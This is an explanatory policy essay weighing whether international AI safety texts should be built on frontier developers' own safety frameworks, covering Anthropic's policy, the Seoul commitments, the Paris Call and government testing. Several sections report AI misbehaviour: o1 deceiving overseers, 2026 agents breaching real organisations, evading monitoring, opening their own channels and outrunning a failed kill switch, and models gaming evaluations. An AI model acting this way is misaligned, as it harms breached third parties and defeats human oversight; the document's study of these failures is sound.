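# The case for building international AI standards on developers' own safety practices

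## What developers' safety practices are and how they entered international texts

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing rules for their own conduct in 2023. These documents, usually called safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and which safeguards it applies when it finds them. Governments have since put much of the same material into international texts on AI safety. Defenders see this as the quickest way to get any common rules, while critics see it as an industry writing its own regulation.

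International commitments on AI safety can closely resemble developers' own policies. In September 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). In it, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). In clause IV, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they have set in advance.

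Anthropic's promise and the Seoul commitments both make a company's next model depend on the state of its safeguards, and both let the company judge whether the condition is met. Anthropic would stop if it lacked a safeguard on its list, and an employee with the list could check this. A Seoul signatory stops if it judges that the remaining risk exceeds a level it chose itself. The Seoul outcome is harsher, because the sixteen companies accepted that they might have to abandon a model altogether, whereas Anthropic planned to pause and then resume.

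### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2, and the most significant commitments concerned ASL-3.

A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of replicating itself without human help. Anthropic started with biological weapons for the first criterion and defined the second as a 50% success rate across a fixed list of tasks. A stated level of dangerous ability like this is a capability threshold, and a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Anthropic counted whatever the model could do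 after further training that cost less than 1% of the original run, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove its trained refusals for that price.

Anthropic committed to running its evaluations every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power that an equally capable model would have needed without any improvement in training methods). It designed the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin in effective compute before the ability that worried it. If a model narrowly avoids the trigger at one test, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the real threshold. This margin depends on the accuracy of the tests, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

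Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights (the trained model's parameters) well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them, and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before the company released the model, world-class specialists had to spend at least many dozens of hours per subject attacking it without extracting help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. If a model met an evaluation's trigger before the security measures were finished, training had to stop. If a model turned out to have passed the threshold already, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

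Most of these parts reappear in the Seoul commitments, without the numbers.

| Part of a framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (clause I) |
| Threshold | Two defined abilities, one with a 50% pass mark | Each company defines its own and explains how it did so (clause II) |
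| Safeguards | Security that most non-state thieves cannot beat; attacks by expert testers | Changes to system behaviour; "robust" security for unreleased weights (clause III) |
| When safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | No development or deployment, "in the extreme" (clause IV) |
| Oversight | Board approves changes; a designated officer reports each quarter | Company assigns roles, responsibilities and resources (clause VI) |

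Sixteen firms with very different models could hardly have agreed on Anthropic's figures, so a common text had to be somewhat less precise. Clause II also gives the companies' home governments a say in the thresholds "as appropriate".

### The first frameworks and what replaced them

OpenAI followed Anthropic with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and has revised it since. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, later counted twelve companies with a published policy. By then, four more firms had joined the original sixteen signatories.

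These documents affect decisions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally, and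 protection against misuse on public release.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 2 April 2026, now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". For example, at the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers in general reach security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. Its own promise is to have protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 set, applied to more kinds of use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further change to that threshold and a change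 to the threshold for automated AI research.

Clause IV of the Seoul commitments therefore remains in place, although the unconditional promise it resembles has been dropped. Anthropic signed the commitments, and has arguably now broken them. But the signatories reserved the right to let their approaches evolve if they explained the change in public, and Anthropic explained its change at length, so it is probably within its rights under the letter of the text. A sceptic would answer that a promise never to exceed a limit is worth little when the company that made it can change the limit.

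### From the White House to the Paris Call

The first of these texts came slightly before the first framework. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments (public pledges that carry no legal penalty of their own) from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to protect model weights and to red-team their models (have people attack them in search of dangerous behaviour), with cyber and biological risks as priorities. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not agreed how a bad red-teaming result should affect the decision to release a model.

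Anthropic's framework of September 2023 filled that gap with thresholds. It also drew on Anthropic's White House pledges, which the company acknowledged overlapped substantially with its measures for existing models. The British government took up the idea around its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, asking companies to publish their safety policies and issuing a supporting document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it had adopted its own policy unilaterally and would like all frontier developers to do the same.

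In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. The UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the Hiroshima code and the White House pledges among the agreements that the commitments built on.

The Seoul text of 21 May 2024 joins the two strands. Its opening repeats much of the White House list, including tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images, while its numbered clauses are structured like a company framework. Companies without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text left each company to set its own thresholds for severe risks, but governments decided to work on shared ones. According to the UK government's *New commitment to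 deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to this at Seoul, and the risks covered include AI that helps people build biological and chemical weapons.

Companies made another set of voluntary commitments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which is presented as a joint undertaking of policy makers, researchers and developers. Heads of government and company executives both signed it, promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models "building on existing frameworks". Developers also promised to keep mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. The text lists the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among its forerunners, but not the New Delhi commitments or the White House pledges.

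The Paris Call's signatories vary with the date of the list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under another title, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list. Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu had all signed at Seoul, so the Paris Call has more governments behind it than the Seoul commitments but fewer of the leading firms. Stanciuc also reported that it contains no shared risk limits, two and a half years after the 27 nations set out to develop some.

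### Content, pen and endorsement

When a company's practice appears in one of these texts, the company may have supplied the content, drafted the text, or only endorsed what someone else drafted. Supplying the content means the company was already following the practice before anyone wrote it into a shared document. Drafting means deciding the wording and what to leave out. People who argue about the texts often move between these claims without distinguishing them, but the evidence for each is different.

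There is good evidence that developers' practices shaped the content of international texts, at least for the Seoul commitments. Thresholds, matched safeguards and a promise to stop appeared in Anthropic's policy eight months before they appeared in clauses II to IV. But calling these ideas "the firms' own practice" is imprecise. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, with originating the responsible-scaling approach, and it consulted researchers who were writing a RAND report on protecting model weights when it drew up its security measures. Some of the other material came from the White House pledges. Nonprofits, companies and governments exchanged the material several times before Seoul, and the companies' distinctive contribution was to adopt it and apply it to real models.

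It is much harder to establish who wrote the text. In its press release, the UK government reported that it and South Korea had "secured" the companies' commitment, which suggests that officials drove the process. In the same release, South Korea's minister Lee Jong Ho welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments". AGORA classes the document as one that a private-sector company proposed, though a second editor has not yet checked the entry. None of these sources identifies who drafted clause IV or who decided that each company should set its own thresholds. That decision matters most to the critics, and it could as easily have come from a government that wanted sixteen companies to sign as from a company that wanted more freedom.

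Endorsement is easier to see than supplying content or drafting. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the company was "proud to endorse" the Seoul commitments. Anna Makanju of OpenAI sounded more like a supplier of content when she called them a step towards wider use of safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework". A firm that only endorses a text gets some good publicity and may take on a new obligation. A firm that supplies content gets a rule it already meets, which gives it an advantage over competitors that must catch up. Only a firm that drafts the text can remove what would cost it money, so evidence about drafting should count most when someone alleges that an industry has written its own rules.

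### The defence in five premises

Codification means writing an existing practice into a shared text, voluntary or binding. The case for codifying what frontier developers already do can be stated as five premises.

1. Knowledge. When governments began to write these texts, most of the working knowledge of how to test and secure the most capable models lay with the firms that built them.
2. Floor. Codification turns what the leading firms do by choice into a minimum level of practice expected of every developer.
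3. Vocabulary. A shared text gives countries and companies common terms, such as capability threshold and dangerous-capability evaluation, in which they can compare risks and hold each other to account.
4. Ratchet. Governments can tighten a voluntary text step by step and will find it hard to loosen. They can also harden it, which means carrying it over into law, regulation, contracts or a court's standard of care; the EU's code of practice and recent US state laws are the obvious cases to examine.
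5. No better text available. At the time of signing, the realistic alternative to a text based on company practice was no text, because nothing stricter would have gained the signatures.

Several people made parts of this case at the Seoul summit, in statements that the UK government published. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the signatory xAI, thought they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

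The knowledge premise explains why the content came from companies, and the floor, vocabulary and ratchet premises each concern a claimed benefit of using it. None of the four compares the resulting text with an alternative. All four could be true and the governments would still have chosen badly if a stricter text was within reach, so the case depends heavily on the claim that no better text was available. Even that claim covers only the moment of signing, and leaves open whether a weak text makes a strong one more or less likely later. Ee and O'Brien had already raised this doubt about the White House pledges when they wondered whether these would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

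The rival reading is that the texts are a form of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. On this view, companies chose which of their existing practices would count as safety, and governments gave those practices public authority. On the same reading, the texts also make binding laws less likely, because a minister who can point to a signed commitment has less reason to impose requirements on companies against their will.

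## Whether only the leading firms knew how to test and secure advanced AI

The defence begins with the claim that, by 2023, only frontier developers knew how to test and secure advanced AI. To write a usable rule for frontier models, a drafter has to know which dangers to test for, how hard to push a model before concluding that it lacks an ability, and how much protection is enough. If only the developers knew this, officials who ignored company practice would have been guessing. But other people may have had the knowledge too, or the companies' knowledge may have been less reliable than it looked.

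### What there was to know

Part of the companies' advantage was that they had the models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and in the months between, nobody outside the company could examine it without OpenAI's permission. A capability threshold is meant to catch a dangerous ability before release, so a government that wanted to apply one needed the developer's cooperation.

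The companies also had more practice at elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model that fails when a tester asks a single question may succeed with a better prompt, software tools, a hundred attempts or a little extra training. It may also refuse, and a careless tester can mistake the refusal for inability. If the elicitation is weak, a dangerous-capability evaluation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

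Two studies of biological risk from January 2024 show an advantage that a developer had over outside testers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, asked small teams to plan an attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) made a similar comparison with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants who had GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but again the difference was not statistically significant. However, OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing. An outside group could not have made that version itself, and without it a null result may only mean that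 the refusals were working.

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to red-team GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI could organise the exercise and fix the problems it found, but much of the expertise about what would count as dangerous came from outside the company.

Model-weight security depended least on expertise specific to AI companies. A trained model is a set of files, and the people who knew most about stopping a foreign state from stealing files worked in security firms and intelligence agencies, so governments had more to teach AI companies on this subject than to learn from them. RAND's Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 ways to steal a model and described the five security levels that Anthropic now cites in its policy. They thought that the highest level was out of reach at the time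 and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

### Outsiders and the access they lacked

Outsiders invented some of the earliest dangerous-capability evaluations and then needed a company's permission to run them. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI let ARC Evals (now METR) test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) that the model was ineffective at all three. But ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. Weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions.

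*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., May 2023) set out the general method: a developer should test what harm a model could do and, separately, whether it is inclined to do it. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as universities and nonprofits such as ARC, so it is hard to credit the idea to either the firms or outsiders. Staff also moved between firms and outside organizations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI.

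METR's next study shows most clearly what an outsider could not do. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) gave four simple agents (language models equipped with tools) twelve tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning would make the existing models considerably more competent. They also warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless somebody also ran tests during training, which only the developer could arrange.

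Apollo Research, a British nonprofit that studies deception by AI systems, faced a different limit. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) reports its tests of whether leading models would deceive their overseers in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent, keeping up the deception in over 85% of follow-up questions once it had schemed. Apollo could see o1's actions but not its hidden reasoning, which OpenAI kept private, so it had less evidence about why o1 behaved as it did.

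Governments had some ability of their own to test advanced AI by the time of the Seoul summit. On 20 May 2024, the day before the companies' commitments, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published test results for five models. The institute was about six months old, and its testers got past the safeguards of all five models with basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. But the models were already public, so the institute could report the weakness only after people had access to them.

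In 2023 and 2024, others besides the leading firms had some of the knowledge needed to test and secure advanced AI, but the firms controlled access to their models. Nonprofits had evaluation methods, RAND had a better account of security than the firms did, and a government team could break safeguards. None of them could test a model during training, fine-tune it, remove its refusals or read its private reasoning unless a company allowed it. Defenders of basing standards on the firms' practices can fairly argue that skill depends on access, because testers learn how to elicit the newest models' abilities by working with those models.

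### What government institutes can test now

Governments have since built much more capacity. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy brief, the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada had AI safety institutes by August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. The brief supports involving them in standard-setting because they combine technical staff with a government's authority and can represent the public interest.

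The British institute is the strongest of them. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) also reports the institute's caveat that its cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per test understates what the models can do. In other experiments it had allowed up to 100 million. By 2026, then, a government institute knew how far a token budget distorts a result, which is the kind of elicitation skill that defenders credit to the companies.

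The AI Security Institute also tests open-weight models, which it can do without permission because anyone can download their parameters. It reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Outsiders can therefore learn about a comparable open model's hacking skills roughly half a year after a leading company can learn the same about its newest closed model. That is soon enough for people writing general rules, but too late for anyone deciding whether to release the closed model.

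Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. They also say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use its testing software, Inspect. Their praise needs some discounting because they are arguing for a wider role for the institute, but the spread of Inspect is a concrete sign that evaluation tools no longer come only from developers. The main qualification, also from their article, is that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

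Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute, which it had never left out before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports Anthropic's explanation that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. METR, which is based in the US, did test the model, and Anthropic cited the results as consistent with its own assessment of how far the model could automate AI research. The British institute did get GPT-6 Astra before release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, noted when he told a parliamentary committee that it had not had the same access to Mythos 5.1.

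Later in September it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The testers regained access after 17 days. Here the companies' home government restricted access, which the knowledge premise treats as something companies hold. Britain, an ally with a capable testing team and good relations with both firms, could do little except wait.

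The US has priority access to the models but has invested much less than Britain in testing them. Its institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AmericaTeVe's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. The center hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began to ask why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

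The White House has also become more involved in the US government's AI testing. CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials will move there. The center has a part in the administration's voluntary framework for testing models before deployment. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the US government tests for, or how much of the method comes from the companies.

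CAISSI's public work shows that a government can build a good test without a frontier developer. With Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations, it produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful ends. Experts compiled the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, with chemists supplying the essential knowledge. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models often answered even when they had judged a question to be risky. According to Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, models learn widely distributed tests and then score well on them without being safer or more capable, which gives a government reason to want its own.

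### When the tests failed to contain the models

Companies test models' most dangerous abilities in sandboxes, closed-off computer systems where a model can attempt a cyberattack without reaching real systems. In 2026 several companies found that their sandboxes had failed to contain the models.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but this became public only when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found in an investigation published in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly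 isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI established that its own agents had probably caused it.

More disclosures followed in September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary. Some of the models had reached live systems, and OpenAI reported further incidents that involved US federal agencies. Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. The total covers a wide range of behaviour, including agents that evaded monitoring or set up their own communication channels, so it is a poor guide to the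 number of serious breaches. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had increased its uncertainty. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, called the incidents "early warning shots". He also said that AI companies should learn about containment from biology and the nuclear industry and bring in experts from those fields, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*. His advice implies that AI companies lack some of the knowledge they need and that people outside the industry have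 it.

A defender can reply that these failures mostly came to light because companies were testing for dangerous abilities, as they had been asked to do. Hassabis also judged that the incidents were not yet major, because the systems are not yet very powerful. The defender can also point to tests that worked. At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Finally, the defender can argue that the companies now know more than anyone else about how containment fails, because they have the records.

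All of this is fair, but it does not justify calling the practices that governments copied "working". Anthropic's 2023 policy required protection against thieves and against users who might misuse a released model. Neither measure does much to stop a model from breaking into someone else's computers while its developer is testing it. The same is true of the safeguards in clause III of the Seoul commitments. When governments and firms wrote down company practice in 2024, they included its gaps. The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call go further, but developers promised them seven weeks after the kill switch failed, so the promise probably reflects what developers now think they need more than what they already know how to do.

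The evaluations themselves have unsolved problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in February, in the second *International AI Safety Report*, that testing before deployment had become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. In November the British institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, in a letter that de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view of current safety techniques: "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". If neither the developers nor their best-informed outside testers have a reliable method, there is less reason to copy the developers' method and more reason to learn from their failures.

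### From expertise to authorship

If the knowledge premise is mostly right, and frontier developers have information that nobody else can get, then officials should consult the companies before writing a rule, and the companies should have to disclose what they know, including test results and incidents. The incidents of 2026 make the case for disclosure especially strong. Australia's government needed to know in June that an agent had entered its portal, but the public learned of it only in September.

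Even if the leading firms know the most about testing and securing advanced AI, that does not mean they should write the rule. Carmakers know their vehicles better than anyone, but the US government runs its own crash tests, publishes the data and sets the national standards, an example that AmericaTeVe's story also uses. The comparison is imperfect, because a regulator can buy a car from a dealer but cannot buy an unreleased AI model. A government could deal with this by requiring access, without letting the companies draft the rule.

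The defender's best reply is that much know-how is unwritten. An engineer who has run hundreds of evaluations can often tell whether a model lacks an ability or the prompt was bad, and can sense when a safety margin is too thin, but may not be able to explain how. Officials who consult companies only get answers to the questions they think to ask, and if they redraft a company's text, they may delete a clause that looked odd but was essential. For example, someone could copy Anthropic's sixfold margin into a treaty without realising that the number depends on how often a developer tests and how good the tests are. On this view, the people who have to apply a rule should write it, because they will notice when it cannot be applied.

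This is a serious argument, and it probably justifies involving evaluation engineers in drafting rules about evaluations. It is a less convincing defence of the texts that governments endorsed. If company authorship was meant to preserve know-how, those texts should contain it, but the Seoul commitments left out Anthropic's figures and, with them, much of what practical experience had produced. The argument also applies only to people who have that experience. Companies often send lawyers and policy staff to negotiate public commitments, and Amazon's endorsement at Seoul came from its general counsel. A policy director who drafts a clause on elicitation may know little more about it than a civil servant does.

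People also carry unwritten knowledge with them when they move between organizations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with drawing leading technical staff into government despite lower salaries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators should have permanent access to verify companies' safety measures, according to Fladgate. Evaluators who work inside a company for a year would pick up much of what its engineers cannot write down. They could then draft a rule without answering to the company, as long as it does not control their contract.

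Roberts and Ziosi, who study standards, interviewed 50 people with experience of AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They concluded that formal standards organisations, which move slowly, should handle well-established issues and leave the detailed specifications at the leading edge to newer partner institutions. Their case study was bias in language models, where practice is more settled than it is for catastrophic risks, so the lesson may not carry over completely. The newer bodies they describe as producing such material already include both an industry group (the Frontier Model Forum) and the government institutes. Their argument therefore supports having a body with current expertise write the specifications, but leaves open whether that body should be a company.

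A drafting process also needs more than expertise. The 2024 brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* uses the criteria of expertise, legitimacy (whether the countries and groups affected trust the process) and responsiveness (whether it can keep up with the technology). It rates a club of the Seoul Declaration's signatories high on expertise and low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive process low on expertise and high on legitimacy. Frontier developers drafting alone would presumably score higher than the club on expertise and lower on legitimacy.

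In November 2026 Prime Minister Burnham announced that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute has no frontier model of its own, so its draft will show how much a government body can specify from outside the AI companies. It will still rely largely on what those companies choose to disclose. In the same announcement, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation of their models, but required neither.

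## Whether writing down the leaders' practice sets a floor for the rest

Defenders of basing standards on companies' own practice argue that writing it into a shared text creates a floor that every developer is expected to reach. Without that effect, the text might change nothing, even if companies know the most about testing their own models. The benefit should appear at the weaker firms. Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, so a text that asks for such tests adds something only at companies that were not running them.

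A floor also needs a level that outsiders can check. The Seoul commitments set a clear floor for publication, because anyone can see whether a company has a safety framework on its website. Their floor for content is much vaguer. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep its promise to publish with a document that commits it to very little.

### How a floor could work without penalties

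No company pays a fine for breaking the Seoul commitments, and the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris Call includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Wildeford defended voluntary commitments in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the February 2025 Paris summit, arguing that a public promise puts a company's reputation at stake and that backsliding can lead to public outrage and government action.

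Publicity works best when the facts are simple. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* publicly lists which Seoul signatories have published a framework and which have not. A journalist or job applicant can ask a company that has not published one why it hasn't.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated developers' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They note that investors can use such ratings to judge their exposure, and that a company that builds a product on another company's model may inherit operational and legal risks. Developers seem to respond to ratings most when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A specific promise by one company also makes it harder for the others to call the same promise impractical.

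The fear of being the only firm without a framework grows as more firms publish one. When only two firms out of twenty have published, the other eighteen have nothing to explain, but a single firm without a framework would stand out. A summit with a deadline helps because many firms act at once and can see each other doing so.

Wildeford conceded that all of this requires somebody to pay attention. He also described an incentive to defect, since a firm that skimps on safety moves faster and spends less, which pressures its rivals to do the same. Chemical companies once similarly relied on peer pressure to maintain safety through their Responsible Care programme, with disputed results.

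### Five developers and a floor

Suppose five developers score 8, 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 10 on their safeguards, an average of 4.8. If a shared standard sets a floor at 5 and everyone meets it, the two weakest firms rise to 5 and the average rises to 6.0. But the two strongest firms are now exceeding the standard at their own expense. If they relax to it, all five firms score 5 and the average falls to 5.0, though the lowest score is still up from 1.

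On either measure, even the relaxed outcome is better than no floor, but this changes if the most capable model carries most of the risk. Suppose the firm scoring 8 has by far the strongest model and accounts for 60% of the total risk, while the other four account for 10% each. The table weights the scores by these shares and adds a case in which the two weakest firms ignore the floor while the leaders relax to it anyway.

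| Case | Scores | Average | Worst | Weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 8, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4.8 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Floor at 5, leaders hold | 8, 7, 5, 5, 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Floor at 5, leaders relax | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Weakest ignore it, leaders relax | 5, 5, 5, 3, 1 | 3.8 | 1 | 4.4 |

When scores are weighted by risk, a floor is worse than no floor if the leaders relax to it (5.0 against 6.4). This result depends heavily on whether the most capable developers are also the most careful. If the firm scoring 1 had the strongest model, the weighted score would start at 2.9, rise to 5.5 with the floor, and still be 5.0 after the leaders relaxed.

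In 2026 the leaders in safety were mostly also leaders in capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the strongest models, had the three best grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. So the leaders' safeguards matter most for dangers that only the newest models pose, and a floor does little good if it weakens those safeguards.

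The worst score matters more once several firms can build a dangerous model. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one developer with poor safeguards and a good enough model. The British institute found recent open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a firm that scores 1 on safeguards today may next year have a model as capable as the leader's is now. Raising that firm's score from 1 to 5 could justify some loosening of the leaders' safeguards, but that depends on how fast the followers catch up.

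### Who published a framework after Seoul

By September 2024 only four companies had published a safety framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Thirteen of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had not yet published the one they had promised. By December 2025 seven of the thirteen had done so: Amazon, Cohere, G42 (United Arab Emirates), Meta, Microsoft, Naver (South Korea), and xAI.

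The other six had not. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks, and 01.AI and MiniMax did not. In total, twelve of the twenty signatories had frameworks, which left eight without one for severe risks.

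The timing is the best evidence that Seoul mattered. The frameworks were due at the Paris summit of February 2025, and Wildeford, writing from there, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Five companies are unlikely to have finished such documents in the same few weeks by coincidence.

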